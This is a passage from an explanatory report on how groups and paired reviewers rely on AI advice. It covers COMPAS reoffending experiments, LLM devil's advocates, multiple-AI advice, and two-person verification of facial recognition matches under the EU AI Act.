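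Discussion in a tumour board spreads opinions as easily as facts. A confident surgeon who dislikes radiotherapy can change the board's mind with one remark, and the minutes may not show whether a fact or an opinion changed it. Members could limit this by each writing down a recommendation and the facts behind it, sharing only the facts, and then voting again separately. A radiation oncologist's information would then reach everyone before anyone knew which plan the surgeon preferred.

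A board may not have time to do this for every patient. It could discuss only the cases where members' first answers differ, but it would then skip cases where everyone agrees because they have all read the same incomplete summary.

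## Experiments that compare groups and individuals using the same AI

Researchers can test whether groups use AI advice better than individuals by randomly assigning people to work alone or in groups and giving everyone the same cases and advice. None of the breast-screening studies did this, but Chiang and colleagues did, with 326 American online workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were about as accurate.

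### Predicting reoffending alone and together

The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, whose later records showed whether they had reoffended within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each one, including age, race, criminal record and current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American states have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated 5 or above as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

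Participants first practised on eight defendants and learned the actual outcome after each one, so they could judge how far to trust COMPAS. It predicted five of the eight correctly, and the average participant did about as well. Participants then judged six more defendants without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct answer. In this part, 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups, which had to agree on each prediction in an online chat before moving on.

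Chiang and colleagues intended every group to have three members, but so many people dropped out or went idle that 43 of the 92 groups had only two. Another 22 people worked alone because their groups never formed. The assignment was therefore not fully random, although the two sets of people performed similarly in the practice round.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
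| Followed COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy gap between White and Black defendants | 14 points | 1.8 points |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in reliance were statistically significant. Groups were 13 points better at accepting correct advice and 15 points worse at rejecting wrong advice. These effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool. Someone who always copied it would have scored 56.7% on average, about as well as the groups.

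If people relied on a better tool as much as they did on this one, groups would be more accurate than individuals whenever the tool was right more than about 54% of the time. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, groups would score 67% and individuals 60%, both well below the tool's own accuracy. Groups would still accept more of the tool's mistakes, so an organisation that wanted people to catch those mistakes would do better with individuals, however accurate the tool was.

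When groups correctly overruled COMPAS, their members rated their confidence higher than individuals who did the same (4.09 versus 3.81 out of 5), so they might be readier to defend such a decision later. Participants also divided the credit or blame for each result. After correct decisions, group members gave COMPAS a little more credit, and themselves a little less, than individuals did. After wrong decisions, Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference, so there is no sign that groups shifted blame onto the AI. But the members were anonymous and had only 40 cents at stake, which gave them little reason to do this.

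### What a vote would have produced

As an illustration, suppose that three people each follow wrong advice 53% of the time, as the individuals did, and that they vote independently. By the majority formula, the probability that at least two of them follow it is 0.53³ + 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 0.545, only slightly higher than for one person. The actual groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time, so something about deciding together seems to have made them more likely to accept it.

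The calculation treats every case as equally hard, but some wrong predictions look more convincing than others, and a majority accepts the convincing ones more often than an individual does. This could raise the expected figure for independent majorities to at most about 60%. That maximum occurs when 75% of people follow the wrong advice in about 71% of cases and nobody follows it in the rest, which keeps the individual average at 53%.

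The calculation also leaves out the two-person groups, which may matter more. A pair that disagrees has no majority. If every divided pair followed COMPAS's recommendation, a pair would follow wrong advice unless both members rejected it, with a probability of 1 − 0.47² = 0.78. Averaging 43 such pairs with 49 independent majorities of three gives 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. Under the same assumptions, the groups' under-reliance rate would be 23%, and the actual rate was 24%.

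Persuasion and pressure to conform may therefore have played only a small part. People who disagreed may have settled the matter by using the AI's answer, which was already on the screen. Comparing pairs with groups of three would test this explanation, but several others could also fit so little data.

### The AI as conversation opener and tiebreaker

The chat logs show that some groups did settle disagreements this way. One group discussed a defendant charged with grand theft. The first member thought the defendant might reoffend but was unsure, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

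Many discussions also started from the COMPAS prediction, which a "risk analysis bot" posted as the first message in each chat. Members often began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some later cited it to support their own view, or reposted it so that nobody would overlook it. Members might have relied on the prediction less if the chats had opened with their own answers.

Other groups rejected the advice with little hesitation. In one, COMPAS predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and the first member to write thought the case could go either way. A second objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. The other two agreed, and the group overruled the tool. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups defer to the AI when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member is confident that it is wrong. They support this with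 examples rather than counts, so it remains a conjecture.

A real committee can decide in advance what happens when its members can't agree. It might call in another person, or choose whichever option would do less harm if wrong. Otherwise, the AI's recommendation may settle the disagreement even though nobody intended it to.

Groups whose members thought differently from one another relied on COMPAS less. Before the main experiment, each participant had judged eight similar defendants without AI, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced that person. Chiang and colleagues classed a group as diverse if every pair of its members leaned in clearly different directions. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate.

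A two-person group needs only one difference between members to count as diverse, while a three-person group needs three, so most of the diverse groups were probably pairs. This fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation, because pairs that often disagree should defer to the AI more, not less. But 13 groups are too few to settle the question, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this analysis.

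### Accuracy for Black and White defendants

Among the defendants in the experiment who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants and 11.1% of the White ones. Groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, yet their accuracy differed less by race. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White ones, while individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants and 62.4% of White ones.

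The gap narrowed mostly because groups did better on Black defendants, and partly because they did somewhat worse on White ones. By other measures, the groups were no fairer. Both groups and individuals predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants, by eight or nine percentage points, although equal shares of Black and White defendants had reoffended.

The evidence for the narrower accuracy gap is also weaker than the evidence on reliance. Of the three main fairness measures, only this one differed significantly (p = 0.028). Researchers who test several measures usually require stronger evidence for each, because one may look significant by chance. The standard correction for three tests would raise this p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

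### Logic puzzles in teams of four

Groups relied on AI less than individuals did in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, an Italian experiment by Natali, Marconi and colleagues. The researchers gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone with the AI while the rest formed six teams of four. The AI was a mock chatbot with prepared answers and explanations. It was right about 13 of the puzzles. The researchers made its first nine answers correct because they wanted the students to trust it before it began to make mistakes.

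Each student first had a minute to answer privately. Students working alone then had two minutes to consult the AI and give a final answer, and 69% of their final answers were right. The AI alone scored 68%. The teams scored between 75% and 79%, depending on when they saw the AI's answer. Teams were also less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Teams and individuals were about equally likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right.

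| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Solving logic puzzles |
| Participants | 326 online workers, anonymous to one another | 46 master's students, meeting in person |
| Groups | 92 groups of two or three | Six teams of four |
| AI | COMPAS, right 57% of the time | Mock chatbot, right 68% of the time |
| When people first saw the AI's answer | Before answering | After answering privately |
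| Over-reliance in groups | Higher than for individuals | Lower than for individuals |

The type of task could explain the opposite results. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, even if the chatbot disagrees, but nobody can prove in a chat that a particular defendant will stay out of trouble. Many committee questions fall between the two. A radiologist can point to healthy tissue where the software has drawn a box, but can't demonstrate that a faint shadow will never become a tumour.

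It may also matter that Natali's students each answered privately before seeing the AI's answer, so they brought up to four separate attempts to the discussion. The participants in the COMPAS experiment saw the prediction together with the defendant's details, so they may never have formed an independent opinion.

The two experiments also measured over-reliance differently. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong recommendation that people followed, including those they would have agreed with anyway. Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Only the first measure would count a team as over-reliant if it began with the same mistake as the AI and kept it.

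Six teams are too few to show much about teams in general, because one unusually good puzzle-solver could noticeably raise the average. Even the number of teams is uncertain, since the paper's statistics fit seven better than six. If those statistics are correct, the teams gave 133 answers and got 77% right, about eight percentage points better than the students working alone. Even if all the answers were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about one point in the individuals' favour to 16 points in the teams' favour. Answers from the same team are not independent, so the real range is wider.

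### Advice before or after discussion

Natali and colleagues also varied when teams saw the AI's answer. Some saw it first and then had two minutes to discuss the puzzle. Others talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had another minute to consider the AI's. The teams that saw the AI's answer first finished with 79% of puzzles right, compared with 75% for those that talked first.

Such a small difference between so few teams is very weak evidence of which order is better. Assuming again that all the answers were independent, the true advantage could be as large as 18 points for seeing the AI first or ten points for talking first. The teams that talked first also started from a lower level and gained slightly more. They relied on the AI less. Natali and colleagues suggest they may have already settled on an answer, but they also had only half as long to consider the AI's advice.

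The teams that talked first show what each step added. Weighting the members' private answers by their confidence would have produced 38 errors. The teams made 32 after a minute's discussion and 19 after another minute with the AI. Natali and colleagues conclude that talking to peers improves performance most, but these teams corrected about twice as many errors after seeing the AI's answer as in the discussion before it. However, the members could keep talking in that second minute, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the AI.

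In both arrangements, people first answered privately, so neither reproduces the COMPAS experiment, in which people saw the prediction before forming a view. A committee choosing a procedure would want to know what happens if members see the AI output without first writing down their own answers. To test this, researchers would have to ask only some groups for private first answers and give every group the same amount of time.

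These findings are early, and the technology has since changed. COMPAS gave only a yes-or-no prediction, while current language models can give reasons for an answer and respond to objections. Chiang and colleagues also caution against applying their results to groups whose members know each other, work together for a long time or have expertise in the subject, which describes most real committees. Expert groups may even rely on AI too little, as the London breast-screening pairs sometimes did. Researchers have since concentrated on reducing over-reliance, but they have again tested their methods mostly on online workers.

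### Showing a second opinion

One remedy is to show a decision-maker what another person thinks. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this on people who decided alone, so their results separate the effect of seeing another opinion from the effect of discussion. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15. Some also saw the answers an earlier online worker had given without AI.

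In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion appeared beside every review. Opinions from workers who agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time reduced over-reliance by about 12 percentage points but raised under-reliance by about six. Accuracy did not change significantly. At those rates, second opinions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. They may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

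Over-reliance fell most when the second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI only 30% of the time. Based on the published rates of agreement, these workers were right about only about 42% of the reviews. The participants probably took the frequent disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out who was right about each review. In a second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether the researchers described the same opinions as coming from a person or from another AI.

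A third experiment, with 336 people, offered a second opinion only on request. Only 75 of those who had the option used it, and 31 of them consulted workers who usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared these 31 with similar people who had no such option. Over-reliance was 47% among the 31 and 61% in the comparison group, and under-reliance was not significantly higher among the 31. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

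This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments but also the least secure, because the people who asked had chosen to do so and may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how seriously they took the task. They were also only slightly better than chance at knowing when they needed help. They requested an opinion on 51% of reviews when the AI was wrong and 47% when it was right. Among everyone who could ask, including those who never did, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

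For a case panel, the results suggest that just adding another reviewer's verdict could replace one kind of error with another. Lu and colleagues recommend also giving people the reasons behind a second opinion, so they have something to examine when it conflicts with the AI, but they did not test whether this works.

### Giving the dissenter's role to a language model

A devil's advocate argues against the view a group is starting to favor, so that the group does not settle on it too soon. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. A model has no career to protect, so it could in principle raise an objection that a junior member would withhold.

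*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with junior members of groups with unequal power. They said they felt less isolated when the AI also questioned the majority, but they described the AI's effect on decisions as subtle. One wondered whether it was worth the mental effort if the outcome would be the same.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of using a model to challenge the majority's view. In one, the model generated its own objections. In the other, a member in the minority could also send it a private counterargument, which it reworded and presented as its own. The model's own objections improved the atmosphere of the discussion. The reworded messages protected the sender's identity but often made participants feel less safe and less satisfied. Watching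 colleagues dismiss one's argument when a model presents it may be no more comfortable than making the argument in person.

Two researchers from the COMPAS experiment also worked on the largest of these group studies. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings of every candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only that member saw. The task was a hidden profile, like the one Stasser and Titus used.

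In two-thirds of the groups, the language model GPT-5 monitored the online discussion. Each time someone wrote a message, the model scored three possible contributions from 0 to 100: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or a challenge to an emerging agreement. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that contribution. It had access to the chat but not the candidates' ratings, so it did not have the right answer. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and to members privately in the other half.

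All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the model and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the other two conditions. When the model wrote to everyone, groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts they held about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model.

Some of the improvement may come from better coordination. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the model made unanimous votes much more likely. If only two members found the right answer, the group failed, so a facilitator could raise the score just by persuading the third. Members had a reason to agree, since they earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote. It is also odd to credit a devil's advocate with this result, because groups with the model wrote roughly 60% more messages of agreement.

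The experiment also can't show which of the model's contributions helped. Nearly every participant in the groups with the model received a summary and most received a challenge, so the summaries alone might have produced the gain. Córdova and colleagues didn't compare the groups with individuals working alone. Their experiment shows that a language model can help a group share information, but the model never recommended a candidate, so the experiment doesn't test whether a devil's advocate would stop a group from accepting an AI's wrong recommendation.

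### Consulting several AI systems

Dissent can also come from a second or third AI system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They gave an initial answer, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases, but the AIs were often wrong on different cases.

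People with three AIs were slightly more accurate than people with one on income (74% compared with 71%) and dating (68% compared with 64%), but not significantly more accurate on reoffending. Using five AIs did not improve accuracy further. The next table shows how often people with three AIs changed their answer to match a majority that disagreed with them.

| Task | Gave up a right answer, AIs unanimous | Gave up a right answer, AIs split | Corrected a wrong answer, AIs unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer, AIs split |
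|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When one of the three AIs dissented, people gave up right answers about half as often, but they were also much less likely to accept help when they were wrong. A second human opinion has a similar effect. Unanimous AIs were right more often than divided ones, so following them was usually sensible, and people became more accurate after reading their advice on reoffending and dating. But when all three AIs were wrong, most people who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

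Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed. Unanimous cases probably differed from split ones in other ways, such as how clearly the facts supported one answer, and these differences could explain part of the pattern. Each participant also saw few cases in which every AI was wrong and their own first answer was right, so the rates are rough.

With five AIs, a single dissent had a less consistent effect. For income predictions, the share of correct answers that people abandoned fell from 80% when the AIs were unanimous to 49% when one dissented, but for reoffending predictions it rose from 42% to 50%. Neither change was statistically significant. When the AIs split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate. An organisation that wants its reviewers to see disagreement between AI systems may therefore gain little from buying more than three. It should also check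 whether the systems share training data, because this is likely to make their errors correlated. All the AIs in this experiment learned from the same 500 examples.

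## The two-person check on facial recognition matches

The groups in those experiments mostly had to agree on one answer. In a two-person check on a facial recognition match, both people compare the same faces, often one after the other, and nobody acts on the match unless both confirm it. European law will soon require this for some systems. The second person is useful only if they really look again, and the best evidence on whether people do comes from double checks in other kinds of work.

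### How a face search works

A search starts with a photograph, such as a still from a security camera, of someone whose identity is unknown or in doubt. Software compares it with the faces in a database, scores how similar each one is, and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. A reviewer then decides whether any candidate is the same person. Some software always returns a fixed number of faces, even when the right person isn't in the database, so the reviewer may need to reject every candidate.

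*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Australian Passport Office checked facial recognition matches. The office searched its existing passport photographs for each new applicant's face, because the same face under another name suggests fraud. Officers who used the software averaged about 60 lists of possible matches a day, and for most of them this was one of many checks on an application. When they suspected fraud, a specialist called a facial examiner compared the images in detail. The examiner could clear an honest applicant but had no chance to catch a fraud the first officer missed. Breast-screening panels have the same limitation.

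Police forces use similar software to search databases of known offenders. A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, which is the main reason to have a second person check each match.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the legal rule for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version of the text, an organisation may take "no action or decision" based on such a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a second check adds little if a junior officer can't reject a sergeant's match.

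The AI Act's *Recital 73*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, makes the rule easier to satisfy. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The recital also says the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically.

Neither the article nor the recital defines "separately". The word seems to rule out a single joint verdict, but neither text bars the second person from seeing the first person's answer. An operator could confirm a match and pass it to a colleague, who could glance at it and agree, and the log would show two verifications.

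The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't waive the requirement on its own, but a national parliament could remove it in these settings, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 would still apply, including the need for staff who understand the risk of over-reliance and can override the system, but one person could fill that role.

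The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore have until 2030, even without an exemption. A private company that installs one at the same time and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply.

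### How accurate one reviewer is

White and colleagues tested 24 of the Australian passport officers, seven facial examiners, and 48 students and members of the public. Each person judged 180 candidate lists of eight faces. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or decide that nobody matched.

The passport officers were right on 48.1% of the lists, the untrained participants on 47.6%, and the examiners on 69.1%. Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. The examiners did better mostly because they picked the wrong face less often. They overlooked the applicant's photograph about as often as the other groups did. The test may have understated their ability, since White and colleagues cite research in which examiners' advantage was clearest when they had longer to look.

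Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and had no relationship with years in the job. In a study a year earlier, passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*). According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, error rates can reach 20% even with good, evenly lit photographs. People do worse under time pressure, and in a long session they become much less accurate at spotting that two faces belong to different people, which is what a check on false matches is supposed to do.

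These experiments are old, and face recognition algorithms have improved greatly since. A better algorithm is more likely to put the right person on the list, but if that person isn't in the database, it may find more convincing lookalikes. White and colleagues suspect that such lookalikes already made their task unusually hard, because the software chose the wrong faces from more than a million photographs, far more than researchers had searched by hand in earlier tests.

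More recent studies focus on specialists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) compares forensic examiners, face recognition networks and super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces. All three achieved similarly high accuracy on a very difficult forensic test, but the super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards answering "same person". The examiners were slower and showed no such bias. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022), Hahn, Tang and colleagues found that examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did.

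London's Metropolitan Police has had a unit of super-recognisers. Two of them might both accept the same lookalike because they share a tendency to say yes, so pairing a super-recogniser with an examiner seems safer, although neither study tested pairs of this kind.

### Averaging opinions and requiring agreement

Combining people's separate judgments about faces can improve identification a lot. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues gave students a version of the passport task with four candidates for each applicant. The students worked alone and rated each candidate on a five-point scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match". The researchers then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen students.

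The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, as in the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model. It was 0.873 for one student and 0.941 for the average of three, so averaging removed more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Three students who had done well on face tests a week earlier reached 0.963. Averaging more than eight people barely improved accuracy further.

In 2018, Phillips and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that combining one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm they tested was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The algorithm would probably be less useful as a second opinion on its own search results, since it has already given every candidate on the list a high score. Under Article 14(5), an algorithm also can't replace either person.

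The article also gives each of the two people a veto instead of asking them to average their opinions. This prevents false matches but also rejects some true ones. Balsdon's students, working alone, detected 74.5% of true matches and reported a match on 20.8% of the lists that contained none. If two such students judged independently and both had to report a match, they would detect 0.745² = 56% of true matches. They would report a match on at most 0.208² = 4% of the lists without one, and on fewer still if they had to choose the same wrong face.

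### The arithmetic of a double check

Invented figures can illustrate what a second checker adds. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. Each checker wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones.

One checker lets through 160 of the 800 false matches. A second checker who judges independently lets through 20% of those 160, or 32, so the pair misses 4% of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2). Of the 200 true matches, the first checker confirms 180 and the second confirms 90% of those, or 162. The pair therefore rejects 19% of the true matches, almost twice the 10% that one checker would reject.

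Now suppose that in half the cases the second checker repeats the first one's answer. In those cases the pair misses 20% of the false matches, as one person would. In the other half it misses 4%. Overall it misses 12%, or 96 false matches.

| | False matches confirmed (of 800) | True matches confirmed (of 200) | Confirmed matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 160 | 180 | 53% |
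| Two independent checkers, both must confirm | 32 | 162 | 84% |
| Second checker copies the first in half the cases | 96 | 171 | 64% |

The independent second checker protects 128 people from a false match but loses 18 true matches. Copying halves both figures, to 64 and nine, while the organisation believes it is getting the full effect of an independent check.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how police use the match. If they would arrest someone based on it, 128 fewer false matches is a large benefit, and detectives may still find some of the 18 lost suspects in other ways. If the match only prompts an officer to look through a file, the force might prefer to keep the 18 suspects.

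Two people who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same faces. Suppose that half of the false matches are easy to spot, and each checker confirms only 5% of them. The other half are close lookalikes, and each checker confirms 35%, so the average is still 20%. Both checkers then confirm 0.25% of the easy ones and 12.25% of the lookalikes. That is 6.25% overall, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, or 50 out of 800 false matches instead of 32. Since face search software looks for lookalikes, 4% is best treated as the lowest rate that adding a second checker of this ability is likely to achieve.

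Article 14(5) also leaves open what happens when the two people disagree. The simplest rule is to drop the match. Another is to ask a third person, as some breast-screening programmes do. If the third person is as accurate as the other two and decides independently, the majority confirms about 83 false matches and 194 true ones. That is better than one checker on both counts, but dropping disputed matches stops more false ones. The third person would have to look at 292 of the 1,000 cases.

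On its face, the wording allows a match to pass if two people confirm it, even if another has rejected it. It also seems to allow staff to keep asking colleagues until two say yes, in which case almost any match would eventually pass. An organisation therefore needs a rule for disagreements before it starts using the check, and a log that records rejections as well as confirmations.

### When people know that someone else is checking

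None of the face studies above compared one person checking the software's matches with two people who could each veto a match. Research on other safety checks comes closer to addressing whether the second person makes a real effort. The situations are comparable because either checker can stop a false match, just as either of two inspectors can catch a defect. Rejecting a true match is like reporting a defect that isn't there.

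In experiments published in 2000 and 2001, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews monitoring automated flight systems did not detect more of the automation's failures than individuals did. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that researchers could only speculate that crew members had relied on each other, because these experiments did not measure effort directly.

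Later experiments did measure it, by recording each time participants supervising a simulated chemical plant checked one of the automation's decisions. People checked less with a partner than alone. In one experiment, two partners together checked no more decisions than one person did alone, so social loafing had eliminated the benefit of the second person.

In all of these studies, the partners worked at the same time. Cymek's own experiments concern people who check one after the other, which is closer to how most organisations would review a face match. Participants searched 320 grainy images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Only one image in ten contained an E, and some contained a similar-looking F. The images stayed blurred except where a participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image people examined and for how long.

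Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had found. In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had prepared. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images. The last quarter had no marks, although it contained nine targets. This pattern imitated a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

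| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind check: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Visible marks: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Visible marks: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Visible marks: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blind experiment, Cymek found no sign of social loafing in either position. The pairs missed 29% of the targets, close to the roughly 27% expected if the first inspector's misses (50%) and the second's (54%) were independent. The pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone (3.0 compared with 1.6), which correspond to true matches lost in a face check.

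When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. They found slightly fewer targets than people working alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 19 people in each position, the experiment could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. The pair's 67% is also somewhat artificial, because Cymek added together the targets found by real first inspectors and by real second inspectors who had never seen those first inspectors' work.

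Being busy may determine whether second checkers reduce their effort. In two earlier experiments that Cymek describes, participants checked chemical products while also doing two other tasks. When they couldn't see their partner's results, they worked as hard as people who were solely responsible. Second checkers who could see the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects. The pairs still found more defects than individuals.

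The partner's reliability matters too. Cymek describes a study in which second readers of a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reader had been very reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. In another study, second inspectors of metal parts were told that their colleague was highly experienced. This made no difference, probably because they could see that the colleague had missed a third of the flaws. People seem to check less carefully when their partner's work looks good. This usually saves effort, but it means nobody is alert when a good partner makes a mistake.

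### Looking without seeing

A reliable machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, all near the end. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

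Both groups examined almost all of each board, took their time and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. The students working alone had spent the whole experiment finding defects for themselves, so they may simply have had more useful practice.

In either case, the result is a problem for an organisation that relies on logs to prove that two people verified a match. A log can show that the second checker opened both photographs and looked at them for 20 seconds, but the students who followed the robot would have produced the same kind of record.

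The second person in a face check may have two reasons to relax, because the software has already ranked the candidate highly and a colleague has already agreed. None of these experiments combined the two. They also lasted only about an hour and paired strangers. Officers who have worked together for years may trust each other more, and they may worry more about a wrongful arrest than participants did about missing a letter E.

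### Sagan's argument about extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on extra people in a 2004 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He gave three reasons why posting more guards at nuclear sites, the obvious response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make a site less secure.

Sagan warned that a new guard may be an insider who helps thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would do this, a site with one guard has a 0.1% chance of employing such a person, and a site with 20 guards has almost a 2% chance. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to respond. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which would offset the protection that the extra guards provide.

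The insider argument applies when any one person can do the harm alone, because each added person then adds risk. In a face check where each checker has a veto, one careless or corrupt checker can't confirm a false match alone. However, that checker could block a true match to protect a friend, and each extra person with a veto makes this more likely.

Shirking and risk-taking apply more directly. In the example above, two independent checkers reduced false matches from 160 to 32. If the police force felt reassured and ran five times as many searches, 160 people would again face a false match. It could also search with poorer photographs or demand less supporting evidence before an arrest. The people who design the check usually don't control these decisions, so the governance committee that approved the system would need to watch for such changes.

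One reply to Sagan is that organisations can design checks to be independent. The blind experiments support this up to a point, since people who knew that someone else was checking still worked as hard as people working alone. But independence doesn't reduce the temptation to run more searches, and it can't prevent two careful people from being fooled by the same lookalike.

### Making the second check independent

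A veto can reveal the first checker's answer, because the second checker only needs to see matches that the first has confirmed. In the example, that means 340 cases instead of 1,000. A second checker who knows this also knows that a colleague has said yes to every one of them. The chance that a match is true has risen from 20% to 53% before the second checker looks. Mixing in some matches that the first checker rejected would hide the answer again. Adding 340 of these would give the second checker 680 cases to judge, twice the necessary number but still fewer than 1,000.

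An organisation could also avoid telling people whether they are the first or second to look. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, first and second checkers behaved quite differently, and people who don't know which they are can't adopt the habits of either.

The evidence for blind checks is better where staff are doing several things at once, as they might be in a police control room. For people with only one task, Cymek found little difference in the final result. Pairs found 70% of the targets in the last quarter of the images when the check was blind and 67% when the marks were visible. If an officer in the street has to decide within seconds whether to stop someone, a full second check may be impossible, but the force could still require one before an arrest that rests on the match.

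Choosing the right reviewers may matter as much as having them work separately. Balsdon and colleagues found that standard face tests helped modestly with selection. Students who had scored well above average on these tests got 77.9% of the candidate lists right a week later, compared with 70.5% for everyone. Scores from an earlier round of the same task, with different faces, best predicted performance, so an organisation would do better to test recruits on realistic lists from its own system.

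The same kind of test can show whether the double check works. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into candidate lists to measure staff accuracy, and airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A police force could plant known false matches. If each checker passes 20% of them, two checkers working independently should both pass about eight out of 200. If the second copies the first checker's answer half the time, both should pass about 24. A result of 12 or 13 would be harder to interpret, because lookalikes alone could produce it. The force could then look at which planted matches got through. If they were mostly close lookalikes, it might need better examiners, but if easy ones got through too, the second checker has probably stopped examining the matches.

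## The West Midlands Police data ethics committee

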